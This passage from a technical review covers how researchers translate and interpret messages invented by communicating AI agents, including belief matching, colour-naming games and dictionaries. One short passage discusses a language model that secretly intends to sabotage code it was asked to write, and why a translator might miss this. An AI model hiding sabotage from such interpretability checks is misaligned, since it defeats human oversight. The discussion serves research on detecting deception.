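where $R$ is the reward for the task (its "utility"), $b_S$ and $b_R$ are the sender's and receiver's beliefs, and the three $\lambda$ values set the importance of each term.

The researchers illustrate the difference between utility and informativeness with a passenger who has two words to help an inattentive driver go straight. If only the task matters, the best words are "straight" and "veering". If the driver should learn as much as possible about the angle of the steering wheel, better words would divide the possible angles in half, such as "left" and "right".

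In the colour game, the researchers trained the agents and then gradually increased the penalty for complexity, which produced a range of naming systems from complex to simple. They then matched each language in the World Color Survey to the most similar system. The average distance (gNID) was 0.15, compared with 0.18 for the theoretically optimal systems and 0.42 for agents that used ordinary symbols and trained only for task reward.

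This result shows that the method can produce a system close to each human language, but not that every system it produces is human-like, because a collection with many strange systems could still score well. Carlsson and colleagues measured similarity in the other direction, from each artificial system to the closest human language, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable. Tucker and colleagues also added a small penalty on varied messages, partly because it made the systems more human-like at a given level of complexity.

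### Differences among human languages

Matching at least one of 110 languages is also easier than matching a particular one. Suppose one human language in the eight-object world has words for "red" and "blue" and another has words for "bright" and "dark". Both the colour and brightness protocols then match a human language perfectly. But an English speaker who takes A to mean "red" will do no better than chance if the sender uses it for bright objects. Similarity to the nearest human language can therefore show that people could have such categories, but not that a particular person will understand them.

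People who share a language may also disagree about colour names. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* tested speakers of Hadzane, a language of Tanzania, with 23 coloured tiles. The average speaker named only about half the tiles, and each tile received about eight different names across speakers. Yet when one speaker used the same word for several tiles, 74 per cent of the time those tiles fell within a single category common to many of the world's languages. *The color communication game* (Brown and Lindsey, 2023) likewise describes clear diversity in how speakers of a typical language name colours. An agent that disagrees with one person about a colour may therefore be no more unusual than another speaker of that person's language who does the same.

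### Changing the distance measure

Chaabouni et al., Carlsson et al. and Tucker et al. all gave their agents colours as CIELAB coordinates. Carlsson et al. also used CIELAB distance in the reward, as Kågebäck et al. had done, while Chaabouni et al. used it to choose distractors. None of these comparisons shows what would happen if the agents judged colour similarity differently.

The random systems give a rough idea of how much CIELAB contributes. They used random prototypes and involved no learning or communication, but 62 per cent of them came within the researchers' threshold of a human language. Much of the similarity between agents and humans may therefore come from the distance measure, although learning and communication brought the remaining systems closer.

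Changing the measure would also change the reward. With Kågebäck and colleagues' formula, choosing a chip that is 20 units too light gives a reward of 0.67. If we doubled the scale for lightness, the same mistake would count as 40 units and the reward would be only 0.20. Agents would then have more reason to use different words for light and dark colours, even if this made their words less like human ones.

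*Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* took the average colour of each object in a collection of photographs and looked for the colour groups that best helped to identify the objects, such as apples and bananas. The researchers compared the resulting colour classes with those of human languages and reported "some success", but acknowledged shortcomings. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* studied colour categories in a network that had learned to recognise objects without playing a communication game. These studies suggest that the need to recognise objects may provide some of the structure that CIELAB supplies in the naming games. But people had chosen the object classes in both cases, so the training still included human categories.

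### From colours to objects

Objects are harder to study than colours because CIELAB has no equivalent for everything in a photograph. The information-bottleneck account may still apply. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applied it to names for artifacts and animals, and found that efficient systems reproduced some of the order in which languages are thought to acquire animal categories.

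Tucker and colleagues used ManyNames, a collection of 25,000 photographs with about 36 English names each. They trained their agents on photographs from a fifth of the 442 most common names, then tested them on photographs of other kinds of object. As in the colour game, the receiver had to tell the target from a distractor. During training, the target and distractor always had different common names, so human labels helped determine which distinctions were rewarded, as in the supervised digit game. A pre-trained vision network converted the photographs into vectors.

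Each message was also a vector, so the researchers could compare messages with GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from English text. They fitted a linear mapping between the agents' messages and the GloVe vectors for English names of the same photographs. They then used this mapping to translate a name someone had given a photograph into a message, and checked whether the trained receiver could pick out the target.

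The receiver's success improved as the agents' messages became more informative, but levelled off once the messages were about as informative as English names. *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints* describes the same pattern for the messages' complexity.

Translation can succeed even when the messages and words divide objects into different categories. Suppose the sender in the eight-object world has four messages, one for each combination of colour and brightness. We can draw them as the corners of a square, with the two for red objects on the left and the two for blue objects on the right. The English word "red" translates to a point halfway up the left side. A receiver given this point can choose a red object over a blue one, even though none of the agents' messages means "red". If the agents had signalled only brightness, no mapping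 could convey "red", because their messages would contain no information about colour. If the four messages also conveyed shape, the translated word would still convey only colour.

Tucker and colleagues also used a measure like RSA to check whether photographs with similar English names had similar messages. With their method, the correlation between messages and GloVe vectors was highest when the messages were about as informative as English, and fell when they became more informative. The eight objects show why extra detail can lower the correlation. The distances between messages match those between the colour words perfectly if the messages signal only colour, but the correlation falls to 0.64 if they also signal brightness, even though they still reveal everything the words do.

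The same extra detail helped the agents communicate with each other about kinds of object they had not seen in training. In the hardest test, with 32 candidates, agents that combined four vectors in each message found the target about 60 per cent of the time, more than three times as often as agents with ordinary symbols. Training agents to do as well as possible on new objects can therefore make their messages less like English.

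## Translating a message by the belief it induces

The mapping that Tucker and colleagues fitted between messages and English names works only if people and agents mention similar things. In the eight-object world, a person might call a dark red circle "red" while the agents send message B, which indicates that it is dark. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposes a method that allows for this difference by translating a message into the phrase that would give a receiver the most similar belief about the world. "Neuralese" is the paper's word for the agents' messages, which were vectors of 64 numbers in its experiments.

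### Two obstacles to translation

Nobody speaks both neuralese and English, so nobody can supply pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Researchers can get parallel data of a kind by putting an agent in a situation that a person has already described and recording its message. But the message and the description may convey different facts, because an agent might choose to say something different from what a person would say, even if it had to speak English.

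Andreas and colleagues illustrate this with a driving game in which two cars that cannot see each other must cross an intersection. The drivers can prevent a collision by reporting their exact coordinates at every step, or by speaking only when they enter and leave the intersection. In a talk about the work, Andreas and colleagues pair an agent's message that it is moving from (0,3) to (1,4) with a person's message, "in the intersection". Both could describe the same moment, but the person's message leaves out where the car is going.

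A conventional translation system would choose the phrase $w$ most likely to occur with the message $m$, as measured by $p(w \mid m)$. Andreas and colleagues call this the direct method. It selects what people usually say in the situations where agents send $m$, which may be quite different from what the receiver learns from $m$.

### Beliefs and actions

Another approach is to compare messages by their effects on the receiver. Andreas and colleagues distinguish a semantic view, in which a message's meaning is the belief it induces about the sender's state, from a pragmatic view, in which its meaning is the action it induces.

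Their example has three shapes: a large triangle, a small square and a large hexagon. One language has a name for each shape. The other has only two words, "few" for the triangle and "many" for the square and the hexagon. The sender sees one of the shapes, and the receiver must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size.

Suppose a translator has to put "hexagon" into the language with two words. "Many" leaves the receiver undecided between the square and the hexagon, so it may pull the wrong lever. "Few" makes the receiver pull the right lever, but only because it believes the shape is a triangle. So the translator should choose "few" if only the receiver's action matters, and "many" if its belief matters.

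The action-based translation also depends on the task. If the receiver had to pull one lever for triangles and another for everything else, "few" would become the wrong translation of "hexagon", although neither language had changed. Andreas and colleagues chose to translate by belief because they wanted people to understand the agents' messages as well as cooperate with the agents.

*Pragmatic Goal-Oriented Communications under Semantic-Effectiveness Channel Errors* (2024) later measured the two kinds of failure separately. Its semantic mismatch reflects the probability that a receiver with a different language misinterprets a message, and its effectiveness mismatch is the resulting loss of performance. The effectiveness mismatch can be zero even when the semantic mismatch is not, as when "few" leads the receiver to the right lever.

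### Calculating a belief

Let $x$ be the sender's state, meaning what it observes, and let $c$ be the context, or what the receiver observes. By Bayes' rule, the receiver's belief after the message $m$ is

$$p(x \mid m,c) = \frac{p(m \mid x,c)\,p(x \mid c)}{p(m \mid c)}$$

The sender chooses its message from its own observation alone, so $p(m \mid x,c)$ is just $p(m \mid x)$. Multiplying the top and bottom by $p(c)$ gives the form in the paper, where $\beta$ is the belief:

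$$\beta(m,c) = p(x \mid m,c) = \frac{p(m \mid x)\,p(x,c)}{\sum_{x'} p(m \mid x')\,p(x',c)}$$

The same formula works for a human phrase $w$ if we know how often people use it in each state. Vectors and phrases can then be compared directly, because each becomes a probability distribution over states.

To compare two beliefs, Andreas and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is zero when the beliefs are identical. But two messages that induce the same belief in one context may induce different beliefs in another, so the translation score averages over contexts:

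$$q(m,w) = \sum_{x,c} p(x,c \mid m,w)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(m,c)\,\|\,\beta(w,c)\big)$$

The best translation of $m$ is the phrase with the lowest score. To translate from English to neuralese, the method searches for the message with the lowest $q(w,m)$.

The beliefs depend on the context, so the method can translate messages that have no fixed group of referents. For example, if Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni's two-symbol agents were comparing the brightness of the two images, one of their symbols would induce the same belief as "the brighter one" in every pair.

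### The eight objects

In the simplest case, the receiver has no context and considers all eight objects equally likely. Suppose the agents send A for bright objects and B for dark ones, while people mention colour 90 per cent of the time and brightness 10 per cent, and use the wrong word of the pair in 5 per cent of cases.

When people see a dark object, they say "dark" with probability $0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.095$. Half of the dark objects are red and half are blue, so they say "red" and "blue" with probability 0.45 each. The direct method therefore translates B as "red" or "blue".

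To match beliefs, we need to know what each word tells a listener. After B, the receiver assigns probability 1/4 to each dark object. After "dark", it assigns each of them

$$\frac{0.095}{4 \times 0.095 + 4 \times 0.005} = 0.2375$$

and each bright object 0.0125. The divergence is $\ln(0.25/0.2375)$, or 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.69 nats.) After "red", the receiver assigns 0.2375 to each red object and 0.0125 to each blue one, so it nearly rules out half of the objects that B allows.

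| Word | Probability that people use it for a dark object | Divergence from B, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.45 | 1.52 |
| blue | 0.45 | 1.52 |
| dark | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| bright | 0.005 | 3.00 |

Belief matching therefore translates B as "dark", although people seldom use the word. The result would be the same if they mentioned brightness only 1 per cent of the time, because every probability in the calculation for "dark" would shrink by the same factor and the belief would not change.

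If people had no words for brightness, "red" and "blue" would tie at 1.52 nats, and neither would be a good translation. The method would still return one of them, because it always picks the word with the lowest score. Users need to see the score as well as the word, because they can't tell from the word alone whether it scored 0.05 or 1.52.

The divergence also penalises false detail more than vagueness. If people could call any object a "thing", the word would leave the receiver's belief unchanged and be 0.69 nats from B, closer than "red" or "blue". Translating a precise message into a vaguer word therefore gives a smaller divergence than translating in the other direction. If the agents had a separate message for bright red objects, translating it as "red" would give a divergence of 0.74 nats. Translating "red" as that message would give an infinite divergence if the agents never misapplied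 it, because the message rules out dark red objects, which "red" allows.

### Searching for the best phrase

In a larger world, it would take too long to sum over every state and context. Andreas and colleagues estimate the score by sampling:

1. They draw a number of states from the game, each with the context that the receiver would see.
2. For each one, they draw other states that are possible in the same context. The receiver would have to tell these apart from the true state.
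3. They calculate how probable the agent's message and the human phrase would be in each of these states, and use the probabilities to compare the beliefs.
4. They average the divergences over the samples.

They score every phrase on a fixed list this way and choose the one with the lowest score. In an example from the talk, "I'm done" scores 0.2, "going north" 0.5, "crossing the intersection" 2.3 and "after you" 9.7, so the translation is "I'm done".

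The procedure needs a way to generate realistic states and an estimate of how likely agents and people are to send each message in each state. The researchers trained one small network to imitate the agents' messages and another to predict human phrases from recorded descriptions or games. They also added random noise to the agents' channel during training, partly to help with translation. Without noise, an agent might send an exact vector in one state that it never sent in any other, and the message would then seem to identify that state perfectly.

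One simplification in the paper's appendix could undo the method's main advantage. Without context, the divergence can be written as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_x p(x \mid m)\,\ln\frac{p(m \mid x)}{p(w \mid x)} + \ln\frac{p(w)}{p(m)}$$

The last term corrects for how common each phrase is. Andreas and colleagues treat it as constant, although it differs between phrases. If we drop it from the eight-object calculation, "red" scores 1.63 and "dark" scores 2.35, so the method again selects the common word. The problem disappears if the program first rescales each belief so that its probabilities over the sampled states sum to one. The paper's brief description of the algorithm mentions normalising but doesn't make clear whether this applies to the beliefs.

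### How much reward a translation can cost

Choosing translations by belief could still harm performance, as the lever example shows. Andreas and colleagues prove a limit on the loss for simple games in which the sender sends one message and the receiver takes one action. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the receiver always chooses the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. If the translation score is at most $D$, then

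$$\text{reward with translation} \;\ge\; \text{reward in a shared language} - \sqrt{2D}$$

The proof uses the total variation distance $\delta$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to the same set of states. By Pinsker's inequality, $\delta$ is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Replacing one belief with the other changes the expected reward of any action by at most $\delta$. The proof uses this replacement twice, so the loss is at most $2\delta$, and therefore at most $\sqrt{2D}$.

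For "dark" as a translation of B, the limit is 0.32, but the actual loss may be much smaller. If the receiver only has to say whether the object is dark, it will answer the same way after either message and lose nothing.

Once $D$ reaches 0.5 nats, the limit is 1, which is the whole reward, so the proposition no longer restricts the loss. It therefore guarantees nothing for "many", which is 0.69 nats from "hexagon". A receiver that responds to "many" by pulling the lever marked "small" does lose every time the shape is a hexagon.

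The proof also has a gap when the receiver has context. The score $q$ averages over cases in which the agent would send $m$ and a person would also use $w$ for the same state. The proof bounds the distance between beliefs under this average, but then applies the bound to contexts weighted by how often they occur in the game.

The eight objects provide a counterexample. Suppose half the games pair a bright red object with a dark blue one, and the other half pair a bright blue object with a dark red one. The agents signal brightness and always win. People have only colour words, which they misapply 1 per cent of the time.

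In games of the first kind, "blue" is an almost perfect translation of B. In games of the second kind, it directs the receiver to the wrong object. But people hardly ever call a dark red object "blue", so these games carry only 1 per cent of the weight in the average. The score is 0.056 nats, and by the proposition a receiver should lose at most 0.33. Yet if the translator turns A into "red" and B into "blue", the receiver loses every game of the second kind, which are half of all games. By symmetry, "red" scores equally well as a translation of B.

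We can repair the proof by weighting each context by how often the agent sends B in it, regardless of what a person would say. The score then rises to 2.31 nats, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee. The two averages agree when the receiver has no context, as in the earlier calculation, or when its context is unrelated to the sender's state. They can differ in referential games where both players see the candidates, including those in the paper's own experiments. Andreas and colleagues present their results as intuition about idealised games, and this gap is a reason not to treat $\sqrt{2D}$ as a guarantee in real ones.

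### Finding a rare human strategy

Their other proposition concerns people who play in different ways. Suppose some drivers report coordinates and others report directions, and the two groups share no phrases. If one group's phrases match the agent's messages exactly, belief matching will translate every message into one of that group's phrases, even if the group is small.

The word "dark" in the eight-object world shows the same effect, though the match is imperfect. People use colour words nine times as often, but the translation comes from the minority who mention brightness, whom the direct method would have ignored.

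The guarantee applies only if some people use a strategy that mirrors the agent's. If the agents signalled parity, a listener could not infer it from any word for colour, shape or brightness. People may also use a matching strategy too rarely for it to appear in the data. The method can choose a rare phrase over a common one, but only if the phrase is on its list of candidates. The list for the driving game left out any message that people had sent three times or fewer, and the list for the bird game contained only the 50 most common two-word phrases.

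### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on two referential games and the driving game. In the colour game, both players saw two colours, and the human phrases were single words from a large survey of colour names. The bird game used photographs with human descriptions. For the driving game, the researchers recruited pairs of online workers, who could send messages of one to three words. They recorded 382 games on five road layouts and set aside 100 of them for testing.

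For each translated message, a listener had to guess which of two states the sender had been in. In the colour and bird games, this was the same as playing the game. For translations into English, the listener was a simple model that simulated a human by scoring how well the words fitted each state. Random translations scored 0.50 throughout.

| Speaker and listener | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
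| Agent to agent, no translation | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Human to simulated human, no translation | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Agent to simulated human, direct | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Agent to simulated human, belief | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Human to agent, direct | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Human to agent, belief | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Belief matching beat the direct method in every comparison. The largest gain came when agents described birds to the simulated human. In the driving game, the direct method did slightly worse than guessing, and belief matching did only moderately better than guessing.

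In the colour and bird games, the method was worse at turning human words into agent messages. This may be partly because the two languages differ in precision. If a human word covers many agent messages, the translator has to choose one, and the receiver may then act on details the person never mentioned.

The simulated human did better with translated colour messages (0.86) than with real people's words (0.83). Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a more effective strategy than people, and that the translation preserved it. Alternatively, the translator may have chosen words more consistently than people do, since it followed a model of average human usage, while the people in the survey sometimes chose unusual words.

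Small differences in the scores are hard to interpret because a simulated listener, rather than people, interpreted the translated messages. Andreas and colleagues report that this listener matched human judgments 83 per cent of the time for colours and 77 per cent for both birds and driving. These figures are identical to its scores on human messages in the table, so they may be the same measurement. If so, they show how often the listener correctly identified what a human speaker meant, rather than how often it matched human listeners.

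The researchers also used the driving game to test whether an agent could cooperate with a person. They replayed a person's recorded moves and messages, translated the messages for an agent, and let the agent drive the other car. The recording couldn't change in response to the agent's messages, so this tested only translation from the person to the agent.

| Translation | Average reward | Completion rate |
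|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.35 | 0.64 |
| Direct | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| Belief | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| None (two agents) | 1.93 | 0.71 |

Belief matching closed about a third of the gap in reward between random translation and two agents with a shared language. The direct method closed about a quarter of the gap and had the same completion rate. Belief matching therefore improved cooperation only slightly over the direct method, even though it let the agents guess the driver's state much better.

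The bird translations also suggested that the agents relied on coarse properties such as size and colour. One colour message's five best translations were, in order, "olive", "puke", "pea", "grey" and "brown". These are neighbouring murky colours, so the message may have covered a range of colours that has no single English name. *Translating Neuralese* doesn't report the translation scores for these examples, so it is hard to tell how closely even the best word matched.

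### What later researchers adopted

Few later researchers seem to have used the algorithm itself, but several have compared messages by what they convey about the world. *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017) replaced beliefs with truth conditions. Its network described a set of target objects in a scene so that a decoder could pick them out. The researchers treated a network message and a human description as equivalent if they were true of the same objects. This is simpler than comparing probabilities, but it ignores how likely each object was before the message.

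*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a similar, general definition, under which a translation is sound if any object that satisfies the original sentence also satisfies the translated one. For example, "rubrum" is a sound Latin translation of "red", but "unum" (one) is not. According to the paper, researchers in practice usually look for sound translations by minimising the divergence between a model's concepts and a reference distribution, much as Andreas and colleagues minimise the divergence between beliefs.

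Engineers have applied related ideas to communication between two machines. *RIS-aided Latent Space Alignment for Semantic Channel Equalization* (2025) describes a growing body of work on modules that convert one network's symbols so that another network interprets them consistently. These modules can succeed without either network's code matching human words.

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, took a different approach and trained a machine translation system without parallel data.

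### When the sender's state is hidden

Andreas and colleagues could see what the sender saw, but Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, asked what an observer can learn from only the messages and the receiver's movements. In their game, the sender knows where a goal is on a grid, and the receiver has to reach it. If the receiver always takes a shortest route and moves right twice and then up, the goal can't be in the two leftmost columns or the bottom row. Each new journey that follows the same message narrows down the location.

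The observer uses the receiver's actions as evidence of what the message means, rather than treating them as the meaning itself. The observer infers from those actions what the sender must have seen, and so the kind of belief that Andreas and colleagues compare.

Cope and McBurney trained a network to do this on a five-by-five grid. It identified 12 of the 25 goals exactly, chose a neighbouring square for another 12, and was two steps away for the last. However, the test was favourable because the researchers had assigned each goal its own message and the receivers followed the strategy that the decoder assumed.

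The observer may also be unable to tell different meanings apart. For example, the receiver might make the same move whether the message means "go up" or "go to tile 9". Observing many journeys from different starting points would distinguish the two, provided the message's meaning stayed fixed. Cope and McBurney's method does not yet handle messages whose meaning depends on context.

### Hidden states in language models

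*Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys a newer setting for the problem, in which language models send each other their internal vectors instead of text. Belief matching could in principle translate these vectors, because the messages don't have to be words. But the method requires a way to generate the possible states and estimate how probable each vector is in each state. In the driving game, a state was a position, an orientation, a goal and a map. For a language model halfway through a long conversation, it is unclear what the possible states would be.

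Andreas and colleagues calculate beliefs from how the sender uses its messages, assuming that the receiver reasons correctly about them. But a real receiver may ignore the message. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) therefore replaces the vector message that one language model passes to another, to test whether the message carries any content specific to the example. If changing a message does not change what the receiver does, an accurate translation describes only what the receiver could have learned from the message.

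Natural language autoencoders closely resemble belief matching but have a different target. One model describes an internal vector of a language model in English, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the describing model earns more reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original. In the terms used here, the two models play a reconstruction game with English as the channel.

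These descriptions can contain useful information. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, the model whose vectors they were describing, about properties such as the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the essay. The describing model also writes freely, so the method is not limited to a fixed list of phrases, as Andreas and colleagues' method was.

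But the reward doesn't require the words to keep their ordinary meanings. If the describing model wrote "red" for every dark object and "blue" for every bright one, the rebuilding model could learn this code and recover brightness perfectly. Belief matching wouldn't use "red" to mean "dark", because it defines a word's meaning by how people use it.

Developers first train both models on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, which makes them likely to start with ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the resulting descriptions can identify an internal state without explaining it.

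Belief matching has a weakness if a model is trying to deceive people. The forum post *Reflections on Neuralese* points out that the method was designed for cooperative games. Suppose someone asks a language model for secure code. One internal message might mean that the model will write the code as asked, and another that it will sabotage it. Both arise from the same request, so a translator that uses only the request would translate them the same way.

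The objection is correct if the sender's state includes only what it has observed, as it did in these experiments. A researcher could add the model's intentions to the state, and the two messages would then induce different beliefs. But they would first need examples in which the model's intentions were already known.

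## Dictionaries and machine translation between messages and human language

Belief matching needs an estimate of how likely people and agents are to use each phrase or message in each state. A dictionary would be much easier to use, because anyone who intercepted a message could look it up. Whether a correct dictionary can exist depends on how the agents' groups of objects overlap with the groups that people name.

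### When a dictionary can exist

Let $M$ be the agents' message for an object and $W$ the word a person would use for it. A dictionary from messages to words can be right about every object only if the message determines the word, or $H(W \mid M) = 0$. A dictionary from words to messages requires $H(M \mid W) = 0$. In the eight-object world, suppose people have only the words "red" and "blue".

| What the agents' messages separate | $H(W \mid M)$ | $H(M \mid W)$ | Dictionary |
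|---|---|---|---|
| Red from blue | 0 bits | 0 bits | Works both ways |
| Four combinations of colour and brightness | 0 bits | 1 bit | Works from messages to words, but loses brightness |
| Bright from dark | 1 bit | 1 bit | Every entry is wrong half the time |

In the second row, the agents divide the objects more finely than people do. With one independently drawn distractor, agents with these four messages win 87.5 per cent of games. If a translator turns both messages for red objects into "red", a human receiver wins 75 per cent, the same as with a human sender. Translating human words into agent messages lowers the success rate further, because the translator has to add a detail that the person never mentioned. If it always turns "red" into the message for bright red objects and "blue" into the one for bright blue objects, and the agent guesses whenever neither candidate fits, the person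 and the agent win 62.5 per cent of games.

When the two partitions cross, as in the third row, a longer description may still work. Suppose people also have words for shapes, and the agents send A for red circles and blue squares and B for everything else. No single word fits A, but "a red circle or a blue square" does. A phrase built with "and", "or" and "not" can describe a message exactly if people's words separate every object in the message's group from every object outside it. Words for colour and shape alone cannot translate "bright", because each combination of colour and shape includes one bright object and one dark one.

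Some messages do not refer to a fixed group of objects. For example, the sender that compares brightness readings uses A when the target has the higher reading. A dictionary based on average usage would translate A as "bright". A person using this dictionary would have to guess whenever both candidates were bright or both were dark, and would win about 79 per cent of games, while the trained receiver would win them all. Translating A as "the brighter one" would work, but only because what this English phrase refers to also depends on what else is in view.

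Codes that language models develop in conversation can depend on context too. *GlossoGen* (2026) describes agents that use a compressed code to report and fix environmental failures. The researchers label these messages by giving another language model the preceding turns and a grammar inferred from that code. The order of a message's parts can vary, and a symptom may appear as a word such as "leak" or as an abbreviation. The agents sometimes ask each other what a symbol means or request the plain form, so even the users of a code may need more than a fixed dictionary.

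### Matching symbols to concepts

If a message contains several symbols, an analyst can try to translate each symbol separately. Carmeli and colleagues do this with concept best matching. The method takes a set of messages, each with a list of the human concepts that describe its targets. They draw a graph with the agents' symbols on one side and the concepts on the other, and join symbol $w$ to concept $c$ with a line whose weight $q_{wc}$ is the number of times $w$ appeared in a message about targets described by $c$.

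The method then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total weight. Choosing the heaviest lines first can miss it. Suppose A occurs five times with "red" and four times with "blue", while B occurs four times with "red" and never with "blue". Pairing A with "red" first leaves B with "blue", for a total of 5, whereas pairing A with "blue" and B with "red" gives 8. With 17 symbols and 17 concepts there are about 360 trillion possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

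If $B$ is the best pairing, $m_i$ the number of symbols in message $i$ and $l_i$ the number of concepts that describe its targets, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{(w,c)\in B} q_{wc}}{\sum_i \max(m_i,\, l_i)}$$

A score of 1 means that every concept has its own symbol and the agents always use it. Carmeli and colleagues also count three kinds of failure. A symbol is ambiguous when it occurs with concepts other than the one it is matched to, and it is a paraphrase when it is not matched to any concept. A concept is unmatched when no symbol is left for it.

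The researchers tested the method on games in which the sender described 20 targets mixed with 20 distractors. The targets shared either one feature, such as being red, or a combination of up to four. The Shape images had 17 concepts, covering shape, colour and position. The Thing objects were artificial lists of five attributes with ten values each, which gave 50 concepts. The researchers compared a Gumbel-Softmax channel with a quantized channel, in which each symbol is a short string of binary digits.

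| Game and channel | Features in a rule | Accuracy | AMI | Match score | Ambiguous | Paraphrased | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, Gumbel-Softmax | 1 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Shape, quantized | 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Shape, Gumbel-Softmax | Up to 4 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Shape, quantized | Up to 4 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0 |
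| Thing, Gumbel-Softmax | 1 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Thing, quantized | 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Thing, Gumbel-Softmax | Up to 4 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Thing, quantized | Up to 4 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0 |

The best score, 0.73, came from the Thing game with a quantized channel and one-feature rules. With rules of up to four features, the score fell to 0.23 and the ambiguity rate rose from 0.25 to 0.69. The agents still classified 77 per cent of objects correctly, so their messages carried useful information, but most uses of a symbol didn't fit a single concept. In the Shape game, by contrast, the score for the quantized channel rose slightly with longer rules, from 0.52 to 0.55.

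The three failure rates help explain a low score. In the Thing game with one-feature rules, the Gumbel-Softmax agents used only 18 symbols for 50 concepts, which left more than half of the concepts unmatched. In the test with the very wide channel mentioned earlier, the sender had the opposite problem, and 99 per cent of its symbol uses counted as paraphrases.

### How high an unrelated code can score

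Carmeli and colleagues do not report what score chance alone would produce, which can be well above zero. Suppose that, for the eight objects, the agents signal brightness and the human concepts are "red" and "blue". A and B each occur with two red objects and two blue ones, so either pairing has a total weight of 4 out of 8. The score is 0.5, although the messages carry no information about colour. The parity protocol also scores 0.5.

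Random codes do even better on average. Of the 70 even splits counted earlier for AMI, the two that follow colour score 1, the 32 with three red objects on one side score 0.75, and the other 36 score 0.5. The average is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 32 \times 0.75 + 36 \times 0.5}{70} = 0.63$$

An analyst could correct for this as AMI does, by subtracting 0.63 from the score and dividing by $1 - 0.63$. The colour protocol would still score 1, while the brightness protocol would score about −0.35. The researchers give a lower limit for their score, based on the heaviest line in the graph, but for the brightness protocol this limit is only 0.25, so it can't replace a chance baseline.

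Chance matters less when there are many symbols, but it still affects comparisons between rows of the table. Suppose the agents use $V$ symbols equally often, regardless of the concepts, and $V$ is at least the number of concepts. In a large sample, the expected score is about $1/V$ for messages of one symbol about one concept, and about $4/V$ for messages of four different symbols about four concepts. The quantized Shape agents used 26 symbols, so chance would rise from about 0.04 to as much as 0.15 with the longer rules. The apparent improvement from 0.52 to 0.55 could therefore be a decline relative to chance. The quantized Thing scores of 0.73 and 0.23 are both well above the chance estimates of 0.02 and 0.06.

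Sample size also affects the score, because the algorithm's matches include chance coincidences. Carmeli and colleagues got higher scores from batches of 100 messages than from larger sets, and the scores stabilized only above 500. Shuffling the concept lists among the messages and repeating the matching would give a chance baseline for any sample.

Concept best matching also ignores the order of symbols. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents an algorithm that looks for meanings tied to positions in a message. The algorithm collects all the messages about images with a given property, such as containing a circle, and finds the positions where the symbol never changes. It then discards any position where the symbol is the same for all images. The remaining positions give rules such as "messages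 about circles have symbol 7 in second place".

Because one exception is enough to hide such a rule, the researchers dropped some messages in a test with images of two shapes in different arrangements. They removed any message that made up less than 15 per cent of a sender's messages for a given combination. They report that the algorithm found patterns related to the properties of the images. But a dictionary made this way describes the sender's most common messages and may fail on the dropped ones.

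### Learning from paired captions

A machine translation system can produce whole sentences, and it needs no list of concepts if it can learn from examples. In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) created such examples by showing a trained sender captioned photographs from COCO and pairing each message with the English caption for the same photograph. They then trained a translation network on these pairs and measured how closely its output matched the human captions.

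This extends the direct method from the previous section to sentences, and it has the same weakness. If 90 per cent of the bright objects in the photographs are red and the captions mention only colour, the network will translate a message for bright objects as "red" and usually match the caption.

Yao and colleagues wanted the translation score mainly as a quick way to predict how well corpus transfer would work. In corpus transfer, a language model trains on agents' messages before it trains on a human language, and they had found that this helped it learn the human language faster. The agents produced the messages by playing a referential game with 2.8 million photographs. The model then trained on a small amount of text in one of ten human languages. Across the ten languages, training first on 2 million message symbols reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts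 the next word, by an average of 24.6 per cent.

The researchers compared 200 versions of the agents' language, taken from 20 training runs. For Hebrew, the benefit from corpus transfer had a correlation of 0.83 with the translation score, 0.74 with game accuracy, and almost zero with topographic similarity.

A language model can benefit in this way without learning what any message refers to. Strings of balanced brackets, which have no meaning, also helped. The Hebrew results include several useful comparisons, all with 15 million symbols of initial training:

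| Initial training | Perplexity on Hebrew |
|---|---|
| None | 446 |
| Agents' messages | 375 |
| The same messages with their symbols shuffled | 383 |
| Messages about random vectors, from the one successful run | 388 |
| Messages from an untrained sender | 575 |

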